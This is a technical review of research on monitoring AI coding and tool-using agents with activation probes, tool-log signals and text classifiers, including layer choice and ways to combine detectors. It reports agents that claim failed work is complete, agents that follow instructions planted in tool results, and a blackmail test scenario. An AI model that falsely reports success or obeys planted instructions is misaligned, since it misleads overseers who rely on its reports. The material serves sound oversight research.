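An agent may also try to submit its work and fail because of a formatting problem. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 26.5% of Qwen3-235B's 3,557 submission attempts on SWE-bench Verified worked, compared with 99.9% for GPT-5. A monitor should use the log to count attempted and successful submissions separately, because an agent whose submissions fail needs its tool repaired rather than a reminder to submit.

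How often agents fail to submit depends on the model and the harness. In nilenso's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never submitted in 12 of 730 runs, compared with 17 for GLM 4.5, 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 107 for GPT-5. All of these runs had hit an error or a limit, so they include crashes that are obvious from a log. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tests lightweight coding agents, attributes 386 of 1,100 failures (35%) to agents looping without progress or exhausting their budgets. The repair was unfinished in those runs, so they don't meet Vicentino's definition either.

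Newer models seem more likely to report failed work as complete than to finish the work and never submit it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave agents software projects to build in several stages. Only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the time limit, and many of those were from Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the stage as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. A monitor for wandering would miss those failures because the agents stopped.

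### Agents that overwrite correct code

An agent that continues after solving the task can also damage its own solution. Cim and colleagues found that 61% to 96% of the runs that reached a correct patch kept it correct to the end. In most of the others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, but 1% to 8% ended with an incorrect one. Even if a probe correctly detects that the work is done, its result could be out of date a few steps later.

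Kim and colleagues studied this kind of failure with TRAJEVAL, a method that compares an agent's run with the benchmark's reference patch. It measures which relevant files the agent opened, which relevant functions it read and which of them it changed. For the last of these,

edit recall = (functions changed by both patches) / (functions changed by the reference patch)

If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent changes four, including those two, the agent's edit recall is 1. Its edit precision, the share of changed functions that were relevant, is 0.5. A run with an edit recall of 1 can still fail, because edit recall measures only whether the agent changed the right functions, not whether its code is correct.

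Kim and colleagues applied TRAJEVAL to 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. In two of the harnesses, 60% to 69% of the five more capable models' failures involved the right functions but the wrong code. They then examined 914 such failures on SWE-bench Verified, from all seven models in one harness. In 39.7% of these, the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. They call this coherence collapse, and it was also the largest category on a second benchmark with four programming languages, at 32.3%.

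In 266 of the 914 cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived. These cases became more common as runs grew longer. In another 97 cases, the agent wrote something close to the reference patch and later overwrote or corrupted it. Their frequency had almost no correlation with run length (0.001), so a monitor that warns only about long runs would have no advantage in finding them.

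The category is broader than its name suggests, because an edit counts as close if it shares more than half its tokens with the reference patch. Of the 97 cases, 5 contained an exact copy of the patch, 25 nearly matched it and 66 partly matched it. When Kim and colleagues submitted the five exact copies, all passed the full tests.

They propose that the harness save a checkpoint whenever the agent's code passes the existing tests. This could also preserve a wandering agent's patch. But Kim and colleagues picked the five patches by comparing them with the reference, which an operator doesn't have. Wrong code can also pass existing tests. Even if checkpoints saved all 30 exact and near matches, they would recover only about 3% of the 914 failures.

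## Errors that activations register but answers do not

A probe can judge an agent's work correctly and still mispredict whether the run will succeed, as happened when wandering agents wrote good code but never submitted it. Similar gaps appear in simpler experiments where researchers plant an error, so they know what a probe should find. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems. Their probe detected almost all of these errors, but its score did not indicate which ones would make the final answer wrong.

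### A wrong result in the context

The dataset contains 500 problems of two to four steps each, generated by a program from templates. Every problem has a clean version and one to three versions with a wrong earlier answer in the conversation, for a total of 1,400 chains. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the planted error is adding 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them.

| Step | Clean chain | Corrupted chain |
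|---|---|---|
| How many pens are in 4 boxes of 6? | 24 | 10 (planted) |
| What do they cost at $2 each? | $48 | $20, if the model relies on the 10 |
| What is the price after a 25% discount? | $36 | $15, if the model relies on the $20 |

The original question is still in the context, so the model can recover by redoing the first step. Other chains contain a result that is off by one or ten times too large, a wrong unit, or a percentage taken the wrong way round (75% instead of 25%).

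### Two questions for one probe

Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate clean contexts from corrupted ones. They used its score to predict whether a context contains a planted error and, among corrupted chains only, whether the error turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows the AUROC for each prediction and, for comparison, the best detection score from the model's token probabilities.

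| Model | Planted error present | Error spoils the answer | Best token-probability signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The probe still detected errors in new problems, and it scored above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from training. But many of the errors may be detectable from the wrong numbers and units alone. Goel and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of the token vectors that enter the network's first layer, and it scored about 0.91. These vectors encode only which tokens are present, so a simple text classifier might have done nearly as well.

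The near-chance results don't show whether activations can predict a wrong answer. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean chains. When a model got both versions of a chain wrong, the experiment counted that chain as one the planted error did not spoil, so most of the comparison group also ended in wrong answers. The probe had also learned only to detect planted errors. Every chain in the second question contains one, so nearly all of them score high. A probe trained on the outcome might have done better.

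Goel and colleagues also pre-registered the hypothesis that a score that stayed high over several steps would indicate failure better than a single high score. Neither measure separated the spoiled answers from the rest.

### What the models wrote

The models' text gave almost no warning of their errors. Without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged in any of 258 outputs. When the prompt asked for a confidence score, the scores collapsed to two extreme values, and Goel and colleagues report that answers were wrong about equally often at both values.

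Token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, was little better. Its peak value had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both Llama models on both questions, perhaps because the peak was the same in every chain. For Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning, the peak had an AUROC of 0.308 for detection, so the model's peak uncertainty tended to be lower when the context contained an error.

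Extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8% on clean chains and from 27.9% to 1.2% on corrupted ones, while the probe's detection score barely changed. The outputs averaged 90 tokens, which is short for extended reasoning, so a length limit may have cut off some answers.

### Retries triggered by the probe

The probe raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of corrupted chains. Goel and colleagues tested three responses to the alarm. The table shows the results for 65 corrupted chains with Qwen2.5-3B.

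| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check its work | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the earlier answer again | 21 | 16 |
| Generate several next steps and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the third method fixed four answers and broke none. A split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the method is safe. The method also used about ten times as much compute for inference.

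Regenerating the earlier answer reduced the share of chains with an alarm to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy improved little. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction the probe uses is not necessarily what produces the wrong answers. But there was little accuracy to regain. Without extended reasoning, the planted errors had lowered accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and the net gain in the table is also about 8 points (5 of 65).

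### Causes, signs and outcomes

A probe can detect a cause of failure, such as a planted error or a failed tool call. It can also detect a sign that accompanies failure without causing it, such as an unusually long transcript, or predict the outcome itself. A probe with a perfect score on one of these targets may be of little use for another.

The arithmetic chains make this easy to calculate. Suppose a detector finds every planted error and raises no false alarms. Over equal numbers of clean and corrupted chains, its AUROC for predicting a wrong answer is

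AUROC = ½ × (1 + c_wrong − c_right)

Here c_wrong is the share of wrong answers that come from corrupted chains, and c_right is the share of right answers that do. For Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning, these shares are 0.504 and 0.489, so the perfect detector scores only 0.51. With extended reasoning, a planted error nearly always led to a wrong answer, and the same detector would score 0.72. Detecting a cause of failure is more useful the more often that cause changes the result. Kraishan's experiments suggest that false tool results can have little effect on the final state in agents.

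Probes trained on outcomes can predict them much better than this. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied the mistakes that Gemma 2 2B naturally makes when it adds three-digit numbers. Its probes used the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, to predict whether the answer's first digit would be right. They were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the examples were errors. The same probes were over 80% accurate on additions within word problems. Retrying only the steps they flagged corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and broke none of the right ones.

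*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a whole solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.72 to 0.85 for four other models. Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence hardly differed between wrong and right solutions, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5. After the first step of the solution, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a word-count classifier.

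Much of this signal seems to reflect the difficulty of the problem. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average scores differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations in four models. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that is an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69. Such weak separation would explain why the probe was poor at choosing among several attempts at a problem. With 12 attempts per problem, its choice was right 62% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 75% for a majority vote.

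Retrying didn't help either. A second attempt at every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points for both models tested, and retrying only the solutions that were actually wrong raised it by just 1 point.

### False records of success

An agent's own record can contain the planted error. In one test case, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. According to the record, the agent tapped the switch and completed the task, but the current screen shows Wi-Fi off. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases on decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single pass without writing text. In the Wi-Fi case, one model gave "stop" a probability of 0.65, although a probe on its activations put the probability that the step had worked at 0.00.

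Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built 1,235 decision points from phone screens, ALFWorld and WebShop. Each has five versions, which vary what the environment shows and whether the record lists the action or claims success. On phones, a screen that showed success made the model decider-4b only 1.05 times as likely to stop. Listing the tap in the record made it 3.0 times as likely to stop, and adding a false claim of success multiplied the probability by a further 2.2.

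The table shows how often, after a failed step, the four models tested in every domain stopped, moved on or bought while making a false claim. The AUROC columns cover only the three models with open weights and only records that claim success, so the claim itself cannot reveal whether the step succeeded.

| Domain | Wrong decisions | AUROC of the model's own output | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
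| Phones | 84–96% | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| ALFWorld | 80–97% | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 53–100% | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

A classifier that used only the input text also scored 1.00 in ALFWorld and WebShop, so the probes' perfect scores there mean less than they seem to. In ALFWorld, a failed action always produces the message "Nothing happens." The phone tasks are a harder test because failure has to be inferred from a long description of the screen. The text classifier scored 0.59 over all records on these tasks, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80. A stronger text model might have narrowed the gap.

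To find out why the output does not follow the evidence, the study copied activations between paired cases and measured how much the decision changed. In decider-4b, information about the phone screen had mostly reached the decision by layer 24 of 32, whereas the false claim gained most of its influence in later layers. A probe on a middle layer can therefore detect a failure that the final output does not reflect.

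False records also occur when no one deliberately plants them. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote summaries of 200 failed phone steps. Its prompt included the screens before and after each step and an instruction to be critical. The model reported success for 78 of the 200 steps (39%).

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made 30% to 40% of certain actions fail silently, then used the probe to veto decisions while agents ran. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

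| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Ask the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Veto by the probe | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

In ALFWorld, most of the checked steps had failed, so vetoing at random helped almost as much as using the probe. In the simulator, asking the model worked as well as the probe. The probe clearly beat every alternative only in WebShop. It helps that the veto applies only when the model is about to commit itself. Buying a product without its required options fails the task, so detecting missing options just before the purchase comes close to predicting failure.

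The probe also depends heavily on its training data. A probe trained on synthetic phone states scored only 0.63 on real screen descriptions. In WebShop, a veto trained on the constructed cases blocked 95% of purchases and reduced success to 2.5%. The 13.5% in the table required 480 labelled states from the same agent.

### The situation and the coming action

To stop a harmful action, a monitor needs to predict what the model will do. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for this in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, each on a different model family, and none became a reliable monitor.

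The first was a direction in activation space that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base model. It flagged none of 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action. The second was a set of probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The activations revealed the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for future behaviour scored 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, a probe trained in one area brought no gain in another.

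The third method added directions for emotions to the activations of Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions had recognisable meanings, and adding them changed the model's behaviour. But directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and weather also changed it, so the result was weak evidence that the emotions mattered.

The choice of training examples may explain some of these failures. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studies agents that come across planted instructions in tool results and either follow or ignore them. Its main data are 141 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B followed the instruction, 99 in which it ignored it and 40 with no planted instruction. A probe trained to separate the 141 cases from the rest detected perfectly whether an instruction was present (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC for predicting whether the model would follow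 the instruction was only 0.672.

Sinha then trained the probe only on the 240 cases with a planted instruction, so it had to learn what separates following the instruction from ignoring it. The AUROC for predicting the action rose to 0.763, and to 0.853 with a logistic probe. A text classifier trained on the same cases scored 0.855, so the improvement came from the choice of examples and not from access to the activations. The model's forecasts of its own actions scored only 0.615.

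The model also affects what a probe learns from mixed examples. On OLMo-2-7B, the probe learned to detect both the instruction and the coming action. On Mistral-7B, it predicted the action but tended to score cases where the model ignored the instruction below cases with no instruction. Retraining on exposed cases gave an AUROC of about 0.9 on both models. Goel and colleagues could do the same by training only on corrupted chains, with the final result as the label.

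### Which wrong answers a probe misses

A single outcome label can also cover different kinds of failure. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, divided the wrong solutions of two Qwen3 reasoning models into three types. They stopped each solution at many points and let the model continue from there, usually eight times. The share of continuations that end correctly estimates the chance V_t of success from step t. The best chance still to come is

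V*_t = the largest V at step t or any later step

Suppose the shares at steps 0 to 5 are 0.50, 0.63, 0.13, 0.38, 0 and 0. Then V* is 0.63, 0.63, 0.38, 0.38, 0 and 0. Step 4 is the fatal step, the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. The dip at step 2 doesn't count as fatal because the share rises again at step 3. If V* is 0.1 or less from the start, the problem is out of the model's reach. If it never falls that low, the solution is a near miss.

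A probe trained on final outcomes had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier based on features of the text. The table shows how often the probe missed each type of failure, meaning that it gave a wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
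| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The high rates partly reflect the 50% cut-off. About four in five solutions were right, so a well-calibrated probe seldom gives a solution less than a 50% chance of being right. An operator could choose a stricter cut-off. The gap between fatal steps and near misses is more informative. After controls for length, difficulty and other variables, it was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model, possibly because the model settles on one wrong answer after a fatal step but has not yet settled on one in a near miss.

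Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same layers, using the success rates of the continuations as labels for wrong solutions. This probe tended to score solutions with a fatal step lower than near misses, the reverse of the first probe, so the activations alone do not determine the order. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

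No individual probe located the fatal step better than a rule that uses only the run's length and always picks a step about the same fraction of the way through. For the 4B model, a probe trained to locate the fatal step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rule. For the 8B model, the best probe reached 43%, compared with 50% for the rule. In the customer-service runs, always naming the last step was also hard to beat.

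Two problems may have hidden a real signal. The labels are uncertain because each step had so few continuations. An extraction error also shifted the positions where the probes read the activations, and for about half of the solutions, the vector meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

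## Which layer to read

The best layer for a probe varies widely between experiments. The table gives depth as a percentage of the network's total depth, so 100% is the last layer before the output.

| Experiment | Model | Layers | Best layer (depth) | Token read | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 (100%) | Last of the prompt | Failed run, by distance from normal |
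| Ruan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14 (50%) | Last of the action | Failed run |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | Last of the action | Failed run |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 28 (100%) | Last of the action | Failed run |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | High at every layer | – | Failure three steps ahead |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 11 (39%) | Last of the prompt | Planted error |
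| | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 (47%) | Last of the prompt | Planted error |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 22 (61%) | Last of the prompt | Planted error |
| | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 23 (64%) | Last of the prompt | Planted error |
| | Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 36 | 19 (53%) | Last of the prompt | Planted error |
| caiovicentino | Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 43 (67%) | Just before a tool call | Successful run |
| *The Lever Is Late* | Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 23 (36%) | At the decision to finish | Work judged done |
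| | Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 51–63 (80–98%) | At the decision to finish | Call to the finish tool |
| *No Better Than Behavioral* | Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 31 (48%) | Change between turns | Wandering |
| *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* | Laguna-XS.2 | 40 | None of 10, 20, 30 and 40 | Last token written in a turn | Failed run, same task |

Some of these peaks are only approximate. For the wandering runs, Vicentino recorded only layers 11, 23, 31, 43 and 55, so the peak for predicting success may lie several layers away from 43. In the arithmetic chains, the scores near the peak are almost equal. When Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis, the best layer moved from 22 to 26 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 23 to 20 for Qwen3-4B, while the AUROC changed by only 0.001. In a third analysis, the peak for Qwen2.5-3B was at layer 27. The AUROC varied by more than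 0.001 between cross-validation folds, so many of the middle and later layers would probably have worked equally well.

### Why the best layer moves

The wandering runs give the clearest evidence that the best layer to read depends on what is being predicted, because the model and the runs stay the same. The judgement that the work is done becomes readable almost 30 layers before the decision to submit it. Copying activations from successful runs raised the probability of a finish call by 0.13 at layer 55 and 0.15 at layer 59, while changes to the middle layers had no effect. An operator should therefore read different layers to find out whether the code is finished and whether the agent will submit it.

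*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a smaller shift in a 42-layer model that solves problems with written reasoning. Probes for whether an error carries forward did best in layers 22 to 28. Probes for whether the model bypasses its written reasoning did about equally well from layer 10 to layer 25.

This also weakens one conclusion from the arithmetic chains. Goel and colleagues chose the layer where the probe best detected a planted error, then tested at that same layer whether it could predict a wrong answer. The near-chance result is therefore weak evidence about other layers, where wrong answers might have been easier to predict.

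The prediction target does not fully explain which layer works best. Ruan and colleagues read the same token and predicted the same outcome in three 28-layer models, yet chose a different layer for each (14, 20 and 28). *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) likewise found no common depth for detecting planted instructions. The signal was strongest in later layers for Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B, Gemma-4-31B and Kimi-K3, but varied differently across layers in other models.

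The depth of the peak seems to depend on model family at least as much as on size, though there are too few models to separate the two. Goel and colleagues suggest that the peak moves deeper as models grow, from 39% in Llama-3.2-3B to 64% in Qwen3-4B. But their largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, peaks at 47%, and their two models with 3 billion parameters peak at 39% and 61%. In the abort cascade, the layer used is deepest in the smallest model.

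The best layer can depend on which tokens the probe uses, even within a single model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was layer 15 when the probe used the last token of the prompt and layer 31 when it used the average over all tokens. The AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.993 and 0.997 respectively.

The method may matter too. Naagarajan and Streif's distance from normal gives every entry of the vector equal weight, so it responds best to a change that affects many entries. Suppose a normal step has a distance of 1 and a failure moves a single entry by 10 standard deviations. With 4,096 entries, the distance becomes

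z = √(1 + 10² / 4,096) = 1.012

This change is tiny, but a trained probe could put all its weight on that entry and separate the runs easily. The distance therefore only works at a layer where failure changes much of the vector, whereas a probe can use any consistent shift in direction, even a small one.

The failures in SILENT-Bench seem to change much of the vector. Naagarajan and Streif looked for a single feature that marks failure, using sparse dictionaries, which break a vector into thousands of candidate features. On the customer-service runs, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full vector. The last layer may also work well there because the model's next action takes shape in it, and an agent that gives up is about to take an unusual action. This explanation is untested. The layer sweep also covered only the distance, so a trained probe might have done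 best at a different layer.

### What chance at layer 0 rules out

In the arithmetic chains, layer 0 is the embedding, the vector that represents a token before any layer has processed it. At the last token of the prompt, the layer 0 probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for every model. This would be expected if every prompt ends with the same marker that opens the model's turn, because the vector would then be identical for clean and corrupted chains and all scores would tie.

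The result rules out a simple leak in which the last token itself reveals whether the chain contains an error. Any signal at a later layer must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

Goel and colleagues go further and conclude that the signal comes from computation rather than token identity, but their own results give reason to doubt this. The AUROC rose by 0.38 to 0.41 between layer 0 and layer 1, to about 0.88 to 0.91. The probe on the average of the unprocessed token vectors scored about the same, 0.91. Attention computes a weighted average over tokens, so the first layer could produce most of the rise just by gathering information about the text's incorrect numbers and units into the last position.

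Goel and colleagues attribute the 0.91 at layer 0 to tokens that come after the error, once the network has processed it. That can't be right, because no processing has happened at layer 0. The evidence for a more abstract error signal is the further rise to about 0.99 in later layers and the probe's success on kinds of error absent from training.

### How picking the best layer inflates a score

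Every AUROC measured on a limited number of runs contains some luck. If a researcher tests many layers and reports the highest score, the winner is likely to be a layer that had good luck on those runs. Suppose none of the layers contains any signal and their scores vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of σ. The expected best score is then

expected best AUROC = 0.5 + σ × E(k)

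where E(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution.

For 20 wandering runs and 40 successes, the standard deviation of the score under chance is 0.080. This gives the following scores when the two groups don't differ.

| Scores tried | E(k) | Expected best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.69 |

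*No Better Than Behavioral* had 20 such combinations, made up of four measures of how the residual stream changes at each of five layers. The standout was early movement at layer 31, with an AUROC of 0.695 and a p-value of 0.015. On its own, that would count as evidence of a difference. But across 20 independent tests without any real effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low is

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰ = 26%

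The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. Here a p-value would have had to be below 0.0025, and no combination remained significant after correction.

Early movement had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 at four of the five layers, but these results are not independent confirmation because neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information about the same 60 runs. The overlap also means that the 20 combinations give fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky result, so the true inflation is smaller than the table suggests. Some of the 0.695 may reflect a real signal, but it is still a poor estimate of layer 31's score on new runs, and the comparison with tool entropy probably favours the activations slightly.

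Choosing a layer on the test data inflates its measured score, and how much depends on the amount of data. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only when the layer was chosen on the test data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the inflation was only 0.001 to 0.019. That study tested twelve layers in every model, regardless of depth. Testing every fourth layer, as in its preliminary runs, would have given deeper models more chances to produce a lucky score.

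Some agent studies are more exposed to this problem than others. Naagarajan and Streif ran their layer sweep on the older corpus and reported their main result on the newer one, so picking the best layer inflates that result little, if at all. They also state that activations beat text across the sweep, but the text embedding beat every layer on the older corpus, where they ran it.

Ruan and colleagues chose the layer for Qwen-2.5-7B on separate pilot runs. For Qwen3-1.7B, they appear to have compared seven layers on the same runs they used for the main results, which could inflate the chosen layer's score. With 800 runs per environment, the inflation is probably small compared with an AUROC of 0.81, but the behaviour-only scorer had no similar choice that could raise its score.

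### How to choose a layer

The safest approach is to choose the layer using runs that are excluded from the final score. An operator with plenty of data can reserve a pilot set, as Ruan and colleagues did for Qwen-2.5-7B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set, then tested the probes on separate datasets.

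When data are scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. *READER* (2026), which identifies the model that wrote a text, uses a version that would also work for agents:

1. Divide the tasks into five groups and set one aside.
2. For each layer, train a probe on three of the other four groups and score it on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has served as the test group.
3. Take the layer with the best average score and train a new probe there on all four groups.
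4. Score that probe once on the group set aside in the first step.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five scores.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. If the chosen layer varies widely across the five rounds but the scores are similar, the exact layer probably doesn't matter. If the scores also vary widely, there is too little data to choose a layer reliably.

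The score used to choose a layer should match the monitor's purpose. Pooled AUROC tends to favour the layer that best encodes task difficulty, so an operator who wants to stop failing runs should compare layers by within-task AUROC. In Labelbox's *where models change their minds identifying branchpoints for nla training*, layer 61 of Gemma 3 27B first looked promising for predicting whether a command-line agent would take a shortcut. Once the researchers controlled for task identity, the signal was weak and spread over many layers.

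The runs used to choose a layer also need to resemble those the monitor will face. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of them, its general validation procedure led to layers 4 and 5, where both probes were weak or near chance on most of the other tests. The study then switched them to layers 22 and 36, chosen using role-play examples. The original layers had been chosen on separate data, which avoided inflating the scores, but results on those data did not predict the later test results well.

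Another option is to use many layers instead of choosing one. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues reported every combination of layer and turn they tested and corrected for the number of tests, which is enough to show whether a signal exists. For a working monitor, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a separate classifier on nearly every layer, then a second classifier that combines their scores. The second classifier is trained only on scores for examples that the layer classifiers had not seen, because otherwise it would favour the ones that had memorised the most. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method requires capturing 31 vectors instead of one, so an operator should first check that it beats a single layer chosen in advance.

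## What disagreement between signals is worth

A classifier that combines scores from many layers still uses only one kind of signal, the model's activations. An operator who also has the transcript and the tool log will sometimes find that the signals disagree, for example when tool entropy has collapsed but the activations look normal. How seriously to take an alarm from one signal depends on how often each reading occurs in failed runs and in successful ones.

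### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a reading is

LR = P(reading | failure) / P(reading | success)

where the vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 is evidence of failure, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of success. To update a probability p, an operator converts it to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies:

odds after the reading = odds before × LR

If 5% of coding runs wander and the rest succeed, the odds of wandering start at 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. In the results that caiovicentino posted, the tool-entropy detector flagged 55% of wandering runs and 5% of successes, a ratio of 11. An alarm therefore raises the odds to 0.58, or a probability of 37%. The cross-layer disagreement detector flagged 65% of wandering runs and 30% of successes. If it also raises an alarm, that multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.2, and the probability rises to 56%. If it doesn't, that multiplies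 the odds by 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 22%.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs, with rounded counts.

| Tool entropy | Cross-layer disagreement | Wandering runs | Successful runs | Chance of wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 10 | 33 | 22% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 15 | 271 | 5% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 8 | 632 | 1% |

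When only the cross-layer disagreement detector raises an alarm, the chance of wandering stays at 5%. The absence of a tool-entropy alarm multiplies the odds of wandering by 0.47 (0.45 / 0.95), which cancels the increase from the disagreement alarm. An operator therefore needs to know which detector raised the alarm, not just that only one did.

These probabilities are much less certain than they look. The ratio of 11 comes from alarms in 11 of 20 wandering runs and 2 of 40 successes, and its approximate 95% interval is 2.7 to 45. The chance of wandering after a tool-entropy alarm could therefore be from 12% to 70%.

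An agent's claim of success has a likelihood ratio too. In the tau2-bench runs that Advani collected, 22% of retail runs and 11% of telecom runs failed. Even if every successful agent claimed success, about 12% of the success claims in retail would be false, compared with only 0.4% in telecom. A claim of success is therefore much stronger evidence in telecom than in retail.

### Testing the independence assumption

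Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the detectors are conditionally independent. This means that among wandering runs, an alarm from one detector doesn't change the chance of an alarm from the other, and that the same holds among successful runs:

P(A and B | failure) = P(A | failure) × P(B | failure)

P(A and B | success) = P(A | success) × P(B | success)

The published results allow a partial test. The text detector for finished runs caught 35% of wandering runs and tool entropy caught 55%. If they were independent, at least one of them should catch

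1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.55) = 71%

Vicentino reports that the two detectors together caught 70% of runs (14 of 20), which is as close to the rate independence predicts as 20 runs allow. This is weak evidence that they are independent, because a rough 95% interval for their correlation extends from −0.4 to +0.5. They could overlap a good deal or tend to catch different runs. Text and cross-layer disagreement are also consistent with independence, since together they caught 80% and independence predicts 77%. The text detector raised no alarms on successful runs, so there is no overlap to examine there.

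Neither comparison covers the pair in the table, tool entropy and cross-layer disagreement, and the assumption matters a lot for that pair. Tool entropy flagged only two successful runs. Suppose cross-layer disagreement flagged both, and 7 of the 11 wandering runs that tool entropy flagged. After a tool-entropy alarm, the ratio for cross-layer disagreement would be (7/11) / (2/2) = 0.64, and a second alarm would lower the chance of wandering from 37% to 27%. The 56% in the table therefore depends on whether cross-layer disagreement flagged those two successful runs.

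### When a second signal adds nothing

If the signals are not independent, the operator needs the second signal's ratio among runs where the first has raised an alarm. When that ratio is 1, the second signal adds no information about those runs, even if it performs well alone.

Adding a second signal doesn't help when the first already contains its information. This is probably why the behavioural numbers that Ruan and colleagues added to their probe brought no gain. Cho and colleagues provide a clearer example. They predicted failure on SWE-agent runs from the sequence of activities, with an AUROC of 0.790. Run length alone scored 0.659, but adding it to the sequence features left the AUROC at 0.790.

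Two signals can also have the same cause. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that transcripts and activations both reveal which tasks are hard. If a text monitor and a probe both raise an alarm because a task is hard, multiplying their ratios counts the difficulty twice. Shared errors may explain why the combined detector of Naagarajan and Streif scored only 0.813, compared with 0.805 for text alone.

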